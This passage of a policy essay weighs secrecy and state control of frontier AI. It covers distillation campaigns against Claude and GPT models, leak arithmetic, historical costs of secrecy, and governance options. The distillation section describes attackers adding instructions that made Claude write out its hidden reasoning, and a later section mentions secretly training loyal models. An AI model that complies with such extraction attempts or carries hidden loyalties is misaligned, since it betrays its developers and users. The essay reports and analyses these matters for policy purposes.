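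Distillation copies what a model can do but not the method that made it good. Whoever does the copying still needs a capable model of their own and enough chips to train it. But the resulting model can spread widely, since several of the companies accused of distillation release their models' weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A later report by the company covered seven Chinese developers and much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) ("Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of secretly using Claude") gives these figures from it:

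| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba's lead over DeepSeek is smaller per day than in total, because its exchanges were spread over three months and DeepSeek's over two weeks. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its hidden reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot passed its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model.

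In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made similar accusations against six named companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also say DeepSeek used distillation to train R1. If so, R1 was not purely a rediscovery, though DeepSeek still had to work out a training method that OpenAI had kept secret.

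The accusers have not published the account records that outsiders would need to check their claims, and they stand to gain if the claims are believed. American companies want protection from cheaper competitors, and blaming distillation makes a rival's progress look less impressive. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. The evidence that the campaigns happened is fairly strong, since Anthropic, OpenAI and three government agencies describe similar methods, but it is much less certain how much the campaigns improved the Chinese models.

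Technical defences seem to work, at least for a while. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had reduced the amount of reasoning copiers extracted by 90% to 99%, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the company's own automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. These are the companies' own measurements, and real attackers may find methods the tests left out.

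The copiers may also have moved to an easier target. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* cites a report by The Information that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's Astra for their latest models after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report is based on anonymous sources, and none of the companies had confirmed it. If it is true, a government could help by requiring every company to meet the same standard of defence.

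Controls on staff would not prevent distillation. A state could do that only by controlling who may use the models. It could keep them for its own agencies, but would then lose the revenue that pays for much of the research. It could instead restrict only foreign customers, but the copiers already use false accounts and intermediaries to get round such limits.

### The number of insiders

A simple calculation shows why it helps to have few insiders. Suppose that each has a chance p of leaking an important secret in a given year, and that none of them influences the others. With n insiders, the chance of at least one leak in the year is:

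P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the results are:

| Insiders | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 500 | 39% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody knows the true rate for AI researchers. It happens to be close to the share of Manhattan Project employees who spied, but that share covers the whole war and is calculated from a workforce that included many construction workers with no secrets to give away.

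Insiders also influence one another. Relatives helped several Soviet spies, including Fuchs, whose sister put him in touch with his courier. A shared grievance can also affect a whole team at once. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but each insider has a 1% chance of leaking in the tenth. The average rate is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least one leak among 500 insiders in a randomly chosen year falls from 39% to about 10%. In the tenth year, a leak is almost certain, and the expected number is about five.

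The formula also counts every leak equally. A hint about which approach works is much less useful to most rivals than a model's complete weights, and a second copy of a design may be useful mainly for confirming the first. Leaks from 50 people who know everything could therefore do more damage than leaks from 500 who each know one part.

### Whether control provokes leaks

Strict control might itself cause leaks, by making staff resentful or by showing foreign governments that there is something worth stealing. There is little evidence that resentment caused leaks from the bomb project, and neither Fuchs nor Hall seems to have spied because of the fences or the censored letters. But Hall objected to one side having the bomb to itself, and an AI researcher might feel the same about a government monopoly on superintelligence. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that belief in open-source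 software could motivate leaks. Researchers with that belief can now join a company that publishes its models' weights, but in a closed programme they might see leaking as the only way to act on it.

The United States drove out Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who then built missiles for China. His case is the clearest example of control backfiring, but nobody proved that he had been a spy. It shows that a country can lose a scientist by treating him with suspicion, but it doesn't show that suspicion makes loyal scientists leak secrets.

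The evidence on whether a controlled programme attracts spies is mixed. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it that April. Yet Holloway found that Soviet leaders paid too little attention to the intelligence they received during the war, and made the bomb a priority only after Hiroshima. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China was not yet making its most extreme efforts to steal AI secrets. A declared national programme could change that. The effect would probably be smaller than for a secret weapon, because any government can already see what commercial models do.

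Harsher penalties would deter some people who might sell secrets for money, which is probably a stronger motive in private companies than it was at Los Alamos. They would do less to deter someone like Hall, who acted on principle. They might also discourage a spy from stopping or confessing. The KGB paid even its volunteers, which gave them more to lose if they admitted spying. Fuchs confessed after a British investigator had led him to believe that he could keep his job.

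On the invented figures, a programme that cut its insiders from 500 to 50 would lose the benefit only if each remaining person became about ten times as likely to leak. Resentment alone seems unlikely to raise the risk that much, but nobody has measured the effect. A comparison of strict and loose programmes would be hard to interpret, because a strict one may catch more of its spies.

But a government might not manage such a cut, because it would bring in its own officials, investigators and contractors, and perhaps scientists from allied countries. Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project as a member of the British team, and the Americans had relied on Britain to vet him.

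## What secrecy costs in research progress

A programme that cuts its insiders from 500 to 50 loses 450 people who might have spotted a mistake or suggested a better method. Historians have many examples of secrecy slowing research. Economists have measured the loss for American patents in the Second World War and for international science after 1914.

### How secrecy slows research

Most simply, secrecy makes researchers repeat each other's work. American academics had to reinvent public-key cryptography because the GCHQ mathematicians who had already invented it could not tell them. According to Galison's *Removing Knowledge* (2004), radio astronomers discovered that American intelligence agencies had long known some of what the astronomers had worked out about their own best instruments. In AI, secrecy about failures probably causes more repetition than secrecy about successes. A rival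 can tell from a new product that something worked, but nobody announces a dead end, so several companies may each use a lot of compute on the same bad idea.

Secrecy also leaves fewer people to find errors. Galison, a historian of physics at Harvard, thinks the US government spent billions of dollars on secret projects that would not have survived open international review, such as a nuclear-powered aeroplane and an X-ray laser. The Navy spent $2.7 billion on the A-12 attack aircraft alone before the project failed. He does not compare these projects with open ones, which can also fail expensively. An AI company can partly make up for the lack of outside critics by measuring whether a new method improves its model.

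Secrecy can stop researchers from combining related findings. *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944) is the best first-hand account of this. It contains Szilard's notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. Szilard had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, but he had wanted to keep results from Germany, not from his colleagues. From autumn 1940, the rules stopped groups working on related parts of the uranium problem from talking freely. At Columbia, Szilard and Fermi studied fission while the chemist Harold Urey worked on separating uranium-235. Szilard and Fermi had made the necessary nuclear measurements, but they did not realise that separated uranium-235 would make a small bomb possible. The American government learned this from Britain in mid-1941. Szilard thought the British had realised it because a handful of physicists there were free to discuss both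 fission and separation.

He also complained that officials took four to eight months to recognise mistakes that the scientists had seen at once. In 1942, for example, the Army chose the firm Stone and Webster to help build the plutonium plants. Almost all the scientists who knew what engineers the firm could provide thought it could not do the job, but officials took four months to agree.

Szilard was an angry witness and not always right. He gave the reactors at Hanford and one of the main separation plants at Oak Ridge no more than about even odds of working, and both worked. Some of his complaints are about bad management, which can happen without secrecy. But his account of the missed bomb is specific, and the two groups were at the same university. He argued that nobody can tell in advance who will invent a better method, so the safe course is to give the basic facts to a large group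 of scientists. Any plan to tell only a few dozen people about each breakthrough faces this problem, because managers have to choose those people before they know who could improve on it.

Secrecy can also deter recruits. Galison says the scientists the national laboratories most want to hire from leading universities expect to publish and to encounter other people's ideas. Frontier AI companies have continued to attract researchers since they stopped publishing their methods, so high pay and plenty of chips can apparently make up for such secrecy. A state laboratory would also have to make up for vetting and isolation.

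The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that much of this loss was unnecessary. Its task force on secrecy, whose members included Edward Teller, thought the government could cut the amount of technical information it classified by as much as 90%. It recommended concentrating on detailed designs and manufacturing techniques and leaving most research open. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, but it warned against relying on vital information staying secret for more than one year. It also pointed out that America's lead in computing and microwave electronics grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. The release probably helped, but the government also paid for a lot of later work in both fields.

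### Patent secrecy orders

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measures most directly how secrecy orders affect invention. In July 1940 Congress gave the Patent Office the power to issue secrecy orders like those that Davida and Nicolai received in 1978. During the war the office issued more than 11,000 of them, covering about one application in 25, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. It lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945. Most of the exceptions concerned nuclear energy, and Gross left the Manhattan Project's patents out of his study.

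Because the secrecy orders shared an end date, Gross could compare long and short periods of secrecy. An order on a 1940 application could last five years, while one on a 1945 application usually lasted only months. He used citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors had built on each invention. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year, then checked how the difference changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. A simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents would have been misleading because officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy.

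Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. The difference came from citations by other inventors rather than by the firms themselves, which suggests that secrecy had kept useful information from outsiders. It appeared in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded. People eventually used the hidden inventions, but longer secrecy seems to have prevented several years of further work.

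The orders also changed what firms worked on. Gross calculated the share of each firm's wartime applications in each field that the government had made secret, then compared the firm's chance of filing any patent in that field before and after the war. Going from a share near zero to 100% reduced this chance by about 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and about 25 points in 1956–60. Among firms without research contracts, the reduction in 1946–50 was about 40 points. Some firms may have continued to invent but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts this explains most of the change, because he would then expect large firms to have reacted more than small ones, and they reacted less.

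Secrecy could also keep products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

Firms with government research contracts did much better. Gross found no detectable drop in later citations to their inventions. These firms had a customer for their secret work, and they could ask permission to share it, especially with military suppliers.

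The policy did keep information out of print. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not become much more common in books and other patents until 1945, when the government lifted the orders. This test cannot show whether foreign spies had obtained the information earlier.

AI developers inside a state programme would probably fare like the contractors, and those outside it like the other firms. A company with government funding and security-cleared colleagues might lose little. Universities, start-ups and makers of open-weight models would lose access to ideas, and some might give up frontier work.

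The size of the wartime effects is harder to generalize to AI. A wartime order deprived a firm of its patent and often stopped it from selling the invention, whereas an AI company could keep selling a model trained with a classified method. But AI advances much faster than most industries did in the 1940s, so losing even one year of further work would matter more. Gross also could not establish the orders' total effect on the country. The fields with the most secrecy grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total loss may have been limited.

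### The break in science after 1914

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) examines a much larger interruption. The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its allies, and an Allied boycott kept them apart until 1926. Date stamps in Harvard's library show that a German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive after publication before the war, and about 500 days in 1917.

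The share of scientists' citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, relative to research from their own country. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way. This suggests that scientists had not seen the new work, rather than that they refused to cite the enemy for political reasons.

Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by following 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on the other side's leading research with those in fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on German work before the war. About 32% of their citations to leading research went to the other side, compared with 6% for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published 33% fewer papers a year in leading journals, relative to the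 biologists.

Losing access to the best research did the most damage. Scientists who had relied on the other side's most cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. The most productive scientists lost the most output in absolute terms. Scientists who had depended on the other side's research also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

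War disrupts research in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues tried to rule these out as causes. The results held when they excluded chemists, who did much of the weapons work, and when they allowed each field on each side to have its own good and bad years. Scientists in fields that depended on enemy research were no more likely to die during the war than other scientists. Lost contact is therefore the best explanation for much of the fall.

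When war began in 1914, scientists on each side lost access to the other side's work. Under a secret American AI programme, universities and foreign researchers would lose access to the frontier companies' results, but the programme's staff could still read everything that outsiders published. Outsiders have already lost access to many of these results since 2023, so they would lose less from new secrecy rules than the biochemists lost from the war.

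The programme's own staff would suffer more if other countries retaliated by classifying their research too. China now produces nearly as many of the most cited AI papers as the United States. If Beijing classified that work, American researchers' position would be more like the biochemists'. AI models that do research might replace some outside colleagues, but researchers could not use them to learn what a closed laboratory in another country had found.

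### Settled physics and unsettled AI

Secrecy does less harm to a programme that already understands the science. Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the bomb's builders had this understanding and AI researchers did not. By 1942 the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the principles of fission. It also had a clear problem, which was to pack enough of a certain kind of atom into a small enough space. After the first test, in July 1945, everyone knew the project had succeeded. AI researchers did not understand the principles of intelligence and could not agree on how to recognise general intelligence in a machine. Martin and Halina concluded that a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment.

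They were writing mainly about funding, but their argument also applies to secrecy. Once only engineering problems remain, managers can divide them up and give each team the information it needs, but they can't know who needs what while nobody knows which idea will work. In Szilard's example, his group missed the small bomb in 1940 and 1941, when physicists were still finding out whether a bomb was practical.

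The success of scaling since 2019 weakens Martin and Halina's argument considerably. Scaling laws gave companies a clear technical goal, and much of the work then became building data centres, preparing data and keeping thousands of chips running. A company can divide most of that work into compartments.

But a scaling law is only a formula fitted to experiments. It predicts a model's average error without explaining why the model can do mathematics or what it will learn to do next. Progress has also required more than bigger models. In 2024 *Situational Awareness* warned that scaling up existing models would stop working when companies ran short of data, and said the companies were urgently looking for new methods. Reasoning models, which depend on a different kind of training, appeared a few months later. More recently, Stanford HAI reported that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B got results comparable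 to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its developers had selected and cleaned its training data more carefully.

Martin and Halina's argument is therefore out of date for large training runs but still applies to the search for new methods. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress suggests that this search now matters more. A state could follow the Defense Science Board's advice by classifying the details of large runs and leaving early research open, but the open research would include some of the ideas that a rival short of chips would most want.

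### Fast progress despite withheld methods

AI companies have in effect already tried secrecy, and it has not obviously slowed them down. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code, and only four had open-source training code. In 2020, models without released training code and models with open-source training code were about equal in number. Progress has stayed fast, and METR found that it was speeding up at Anthropic.

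This is good evidence that secrecy does not stop progress, but weaker evidence that it slows progress only a little. Over the same period, companies greatly increased their compute and began using AI to do some of the research. Either change could have hidden a substantial slowdown caused by secrecy. Nobody knows how fast the field would have moved if everyone had kept publishing. Some of the harm may have been to checking rather than speed. Stanford HAI notes that missing code makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results, audit how companies build their models and test their claims about safety.

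The companies' secrecy is also much looser than a state's would be. They hire from one another, and recruits bring experience of what worked elsewhere. They can also use public research, such as the transformer and the training method DeepSeek published for R1. A company can therefore hide its own results while benefiting from other people's, as long as some researchers still publish and others can change jobs. Strict state control would restrict job changes and might reduce publishing.

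A state programme could, however, make research more open in one respect. If it brought the companies' staff and compute together, cleared researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could share methods that they now hide from one another. That would reduce repeated work inside the programme, but it would also give each spy access to more secrets.

### Whether a 10% slowdown is worth paying

Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security slows research, but argues that the country should adopt it anyway. A company that slowed down by 10% on its own might fall behind its American competitors. If every American company slowed down equally, none would fall behind the others, and the country would still keep the lead it gained from research at 90% of its former speed. He thinks that without strict security the country would have no lead, because rivals would steal everything at once. He also thinks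 a lead of a year or two would allow enough time to make advanced AI safe, but a month or two would not.

A simple model shows when this argument holds. Suppose the leader advances by 1.0 a year without strict secrecy, and the rival would advance by 0.6 without help. The rival also gains a share k of whatever the leader achieves, through leaks. Secrecy reduces k but slows the leader by a fraction s. The lead then grows each year by:

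G = (1 − s) × (1 − k) − 0.6

| Policy | Leader's advance | Rival's advance | Growth of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strict secrecy, 30% leaks | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Secrecy with a 10% slowdown, 10% leaks | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Secrecy with a 22% slowdown, 10% leaks | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Secrecy with a 30% slowdown, 10% leaks | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

With these numbers Aschenbrenner is right, since the lead grows about twice as fast with secrecy and a 10% slowdown as without either. Secrecy stops being worthwhile when the slowdown reaches about 22%. In general, the two policies are equal when:

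s = (k without secrecy − k with secrecy) / (1 − k with secrecy)

The rival's own speed does not appear in this formula, so it affects how fast the lead grows but not which policy is better. That depends heavily on the leaked shares. If secrecy reduced leakage only from 30% to 20%, the policies would be equal at a slowdown of 12.5%. If it reduced leakage from 15% to 10%, they would be equal at less than 6%, and a 10% slowdown would make secrecy the worse policy.

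Much of what a rival gains comes from rediscovering methods or copying a model's outputs, and secrecy rules for staff do little to prevent either. Aschenbrenner assumes instead that rivals steal everything, which makes almost any slowdown from secrecy look worthwhile.

If secrecy only delays leaks, whether it helps depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose it slows the leader by 10%, and 30% of the leader's advances reach the rival a year late. After one year the lead has grown by 0.30, compared with 0.10 without secrecy. After that it grows by only 0.03 a year, because the rival is now receiving the delayed leaks while the leader is still working more slowly. After nearly four years, the lead is smaller than it would have been without secrecy. A government that expected the decisive advances within two years could reasonably accept the slowdown, but one planning for a decade should be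 much more reluctant.

All the inputs are invented. The existing studies cannot provide a real figure for the slowdown, because neither measured the speed of a whole research programme. The contractors Gross studied had no detectable loss of later citations, while the biochemists lost a third of their output relative to the biologists. If those effects applied directly to a programme's speed, the first would be well below the 22% limit and the second above it.

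The most useful things to measure would be how much secrecy slows research and what share of research leaks with and without it. A company could estimate the slowdown by restricting information in some teams before others and comparing how quickly they improved their models. The leaked share is harder to measure, because a company that sees a rival using its method often cannot tell whether the rival stole it or found it independently.

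## Government programmes and partial state control

Without such measurements, a government would have to rely mainly on precedents to choose a form of control. Apart from the bomb, the closest precedents are two 1980s programmes, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Strategic Computing Initiative. In both, a government paid for AI research and set its goals, but did not decide who could do such research or what they could publish.

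### Two state programmes of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason with logical rules, understand ordinary language and answer questions as a human expert would. It called them fifth-generation computers. The target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second, where an inference is one step from known facts to a conclusion. A new institute in Tokyo, led by Kazuhiro Fuchi, did the central research with young engineers on loan from Japan's main computer makers. The government spent about $400 million on the project.

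The institute built working machines, some with hundreds of processors, but found almost no buyers. From the start it had committed to logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and it had designed special hardware for this. By 1992 ordinary workstations were so fast and cheap that the special hardware was hard to justify. Hand-written rules had also proved a poor way to capture everyday knowledge. The ministry eventually offered the software free to anyone. The project did train many Japanese researchers in parallel computing, but this benefit was much smaller than what the ministry had promised.

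The Japanese plan alarmed Americans, which helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, get money from Congress for Strategic Computing. The programme ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. DARPA chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA expected better chips to lead to better computers, which would run better AI software for the three applications.

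In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre along a road at walking pace. It later went faster, but shadows caused it to make errors, and DARPA gave up on it before the end of the decade. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote the main account of the programme, concluded that it advanced computing but did not produce machine intelligence. The technologies developed at different speeds, and DARPA never connected them as planned. Some of the money produced useful results elsewhere, for instance in parallel computers and in a program that helped the military schedule transport for the Gulf War.

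Both programmes set deadlines for discoveries that nobody yet knew how to make. In the early 1980s, most experts would have advised a government to fund hand-written rules rather than neural networks, from which today's models developed. A single national project can stay with the wrong method for years because it has no competitor to show that another works better. DARPA reduced this risk somewhat by funding many separate groups. Today the risk is greatest in the search for new algorithms.

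### The Genesis Mission

The US government's current AI programme is closer to Strategic Computing than to the Manhattan Project. President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy is linking the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform, which researchers can use to train scientific models and run AI agents that plan experiments. By the end of 2025, the department had signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

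Under the Genesis Mission, the government chooses the scientific problems and sets security rules for people who use its machines and data, but it does not decide whom OpenAI may hire or what Anthropic may publish. The programme shows that a government can coordinate research without taking over the companies, but it does nothing to keep the companies' methods secret.

### Four forms of control

A government that wanted more control could choose among several arrangements, which differ in how many people they affect.

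| Form | Who runs the research | Whom the state controls | What the state controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged national project | Government | All frontier staff | Jobs, publication, compute, weights and their use |
| Private firms with cleared staff | Companies | Staff who handle secrets | Access, exports and foreign ownership |
| Open research with secret last steps | Universities and companies | Staff on the largest training runs | Weights and details of those runs |
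| Licensing or review before release | Companies | Almost no individual researchers | Training, use or release of particular models |

### A merged national project

Sam Altman has said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all intellectual work, might have been better as a government project, even though his company would lose its independence. There is a serious case for this, because decisions that could affect everyone would rest with people voters can remove, and American companies would no longer have a reason to cut corners to beat one another. In June 2026 OpenAI asked for much less than a government project. It called for a binding national framework with independent audits and mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily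 submit models*.

A president might be able to create a merged project without buying the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct the supply of essential goods and make companies accept national defence contracts. If the government directed enough chips to its own project, nobody else could carry out a frontier training run. She notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

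Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts and proposes seven features to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it would be a good idea. The most important is probably a board of technical experts that Congress would legally empower to approve or stop new training runs. The project would set risk thresholds for pausing work, and both senior managers and technical staff could call an emergency pause. Auditors and a separate risk team would check the managers' work. One group would follow rival countries' progress and prepare for diplomatic crises, and another would develop ways to verify an international agreement. The last feature is a plan limiting what AI systems may do when they help with research.

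The remaining feature is a reporting system. Technical staff would report on their models at fixed intervals, whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Effective compute includes better algorithms as well as more chips. Urgent warnings would use something like CRITIC, an American intelligence system that in its first year cut the time to get critical news to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

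These proposals address a weakness of secret programmes, in which staff cannot take their worries to outsiders. But a board has power only if it knows what is happening. Even Harry Truman did not learn the details of the Manhattan Project until he became president, and officials who want to move quickly might keep an AI board equally uninformed.

### One Western project or several

The fullest comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research group called a rough research note. It concludes that nobody should be confident that merging the projects would be good. Its best guess is that merging would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power.

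A merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, though teams inside one project could still compete. Regulation might also reduce it. Some competition is useful, however, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible.

The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling the companies' compute should speed up the American project and increase its lead, which would give it time to slow down later and work on safety. But a large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China might respond by merging its own projects. There is a small precedent from the 1980s, when Japan's announcement helped to start an American programme within two years. China might also try to slow the American project down, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. And politicians who had justified the project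 as a race might find it hard to pause even with a big lead.

Earlier estimates allow a rough comparison between the gain from pooling compute and the delay from bureaucracy. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months, and every doubling is worth the same, then five equal companies that merged would each gain about seven and a half months from having five times as much compute. If bureaucracy made the merged project 20% slower, it would lose 2.4 months a year, which would cancel the gain in about three years. Sharing the companies' secrets would increase the gain, while continuing to serve all their customers would reduce it.

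Forethought is similarly unsure about security. A single project would have fewer security systems to attack, more money and better access to government help. But a declared national project would be a more attractive target, so attacks might come sooner and be more serious. A very large project could also have more people and buildings than several small ones combined, and some weaknesses grow with those numbers. On balance, Forethought expects that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but that China would try harder to steal them. Merging projects might therefore protect weights more from criminals and small states than from China.

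Merging companies into one project would not by itself reduce the number of insiders. If five companies each have 100 people who know important secrets, the merged project starts with 500. The chance that somebody leaks something is the same as before, but the leaker may now know all five companies' methods. The merger would make the project safer from spies only if it also divided staff into compartments or removed people whose work overlapped.

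Forethought is most concerned about concentrated power. With only one project, no rival company would have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than the government. It would also be closer to the president than any of several companies could be. A small group might use the project to seize power, perhaps by secretly training the models to be loyal to them.

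Better design could reduce this risk. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop it from lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought doubts that such rules would be strong enough, because a government could abandon them once the project was powerful, whereas a company has to sell good products to survive.

The note also gives reasons its best guess could be wrong. A single project might be the only kind that can be secure enough, regulation might fail to restrain the companies, China might lack the chips to respond, or someone might design a single project that actually limited its own power. The balance also depends on the danger from AI systems that escape human control, which the note puts at less than 10%, lower than many in the field do. People who think this danger is much greater could reasonably accept more concentration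 of power in return for less racing.

Forethought disagrees with people who argue that a merger of AGI projects is inevitable and that governments should therefore concentrate on doing it well. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but a second project can still pay for itself if revenue is more than twice the cost of building AGI. A government that wants close involvement can also get it through contracts and partnerships, as it does with arms makers.

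Events since 2024 have most weakened the assumption that several companies can be secure enough. Harris and Harris found serious weaknesses, and an OpenAI employee allegedly bugged a meeting room. Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei asks for laws to slow frontier AI"). This suggests that its security had been poor, but also that a private company can do a good deal to improve it.

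### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer rejects both full nationalisation and partial ownership. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets show which ideas work, because many firms try different products and methods and the failures lose money. If the government owned the firms, officials would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support, and politics would influence their choices. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

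Thierer wrote in June 2026, when public ownership had become a practical question. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed taking shares or part of the profits.

The Fifth Generation project supports Thierer's argument well, since officials chose one method early and the market developed in a different direction. The Manhattan Project supports it less, because its leaders funded several ways of making bomb material at once when they did not know which would work. A well-funded state programme can try competing methods, but someone has to be willing to end the ones that fail. Thierer's argument is also weaker against secrecy rules than against state ownership. A government might own half of a company's shares and still let everyone publish and resign freely, or it could own none and forbid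 both.

### Private firms with cleared staff

The American arms industry is the best example of strong state control over private companies. Lockheed Martin and Boeing belong to their shareholders, but the government is their main customer and decides which of their staff may see classified information. Bostrom (2025) lists other government powers in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*: the government restricts what foreigners may learn, places its own inspectors in factories and can put its orders ahead of other customers'; it can block foreign investors or limit their votes and their access to information.

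This arrangement can protect a secret for years. Lockheed's F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the Air Force did not admit that it existed until 1988. But AI companies pay for much of their research by selling their models to the public, which Lockheed did not have to do with the F-117. They could still sell access to the models while keeping training methods secret among cleared staff, although this would not stop others from distilling the models. They would also need exceptions to the clearance rules for many of their foreign researchers.

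Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, wants to keep companies private for a different reason. Under his open global investment model, one or more AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals such as China. The host government would regulate the companies and could vet their technical staff, but would promise not to seize them. Bostrom hopes that foreign investors would then have less reason to race or sabotage the work, and that rich and powerful Americans with shares would resist nationalisation.

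He argues that this would be fairer to the world than an American state project. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction p of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is:

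G = 1 − p = 1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom guesses that the figure for worldwide share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal. Both numbers are still close to the maximum, and they measure ownership better than control. In his example, ordinary shares have one vote each and a special class, which could go to the founders, has 1,000 votes per share. If 1% of shares were special, their holders would have 91% of the votes.

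The model would make some kinds of secrecy harder. Bostrom acknowledges that a publicly traded company has to disclose information that competitors may find useful. He also suggests protecting investors by spreading data centres across several countries, or by giving foreign governments electronic keys, so that an American data centre would run only while enough of those governments kept sending approval. A government worried about theft would probably want to keep the weights at home and let nobody abroad switch off the machines.

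Bostrom's model compares better with the alternatives he considers than with an ideal. One alternative, an international laboratory like CERN, the physics centre near Geneva, would share control more widely, but it would need a lot of public money and could hardly keep secrets with staff from so many countries. Another is a consortium like Intelsat, which built a satellite network in the 1960s and gave member countries votes according to their investment and use. Bostrom thinks private shareholders would protect a company's independence better than member states could, and that ordinary company law would be quicker to use than a new treaty. None of these arrangements would stop China from continuing its own work.

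### Open research with secret last steps

Fusion research shows how a state can keep a small part of a field secret. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made public their work on holding hot gas in magnetic fields to generate power, but they kept secret the design of the hydrogen bomb, which also uses fusion. Scientists from rival countries could then work on reactors together, because a magnetic reactor is very different from a bomb.

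For AI, the equivalent would be to classify only the weights and detailed records of the largest training runs, in line with the Defense Science Board's advice. The rule would affect perhaps a few thousand people at a few companies, which could enforce it. Universities could carry on as before.

AI has no boundary as clear as the one between a reactor and a bomb, because the method behind a frontier model may also work on a small one. A state that kept only some steps secret would also have to include some research, because knowledge of which methods work at scale is among a company's most valuable secrets. Partial state control therefore protects finished models fairly well but new ideas rather poorly.

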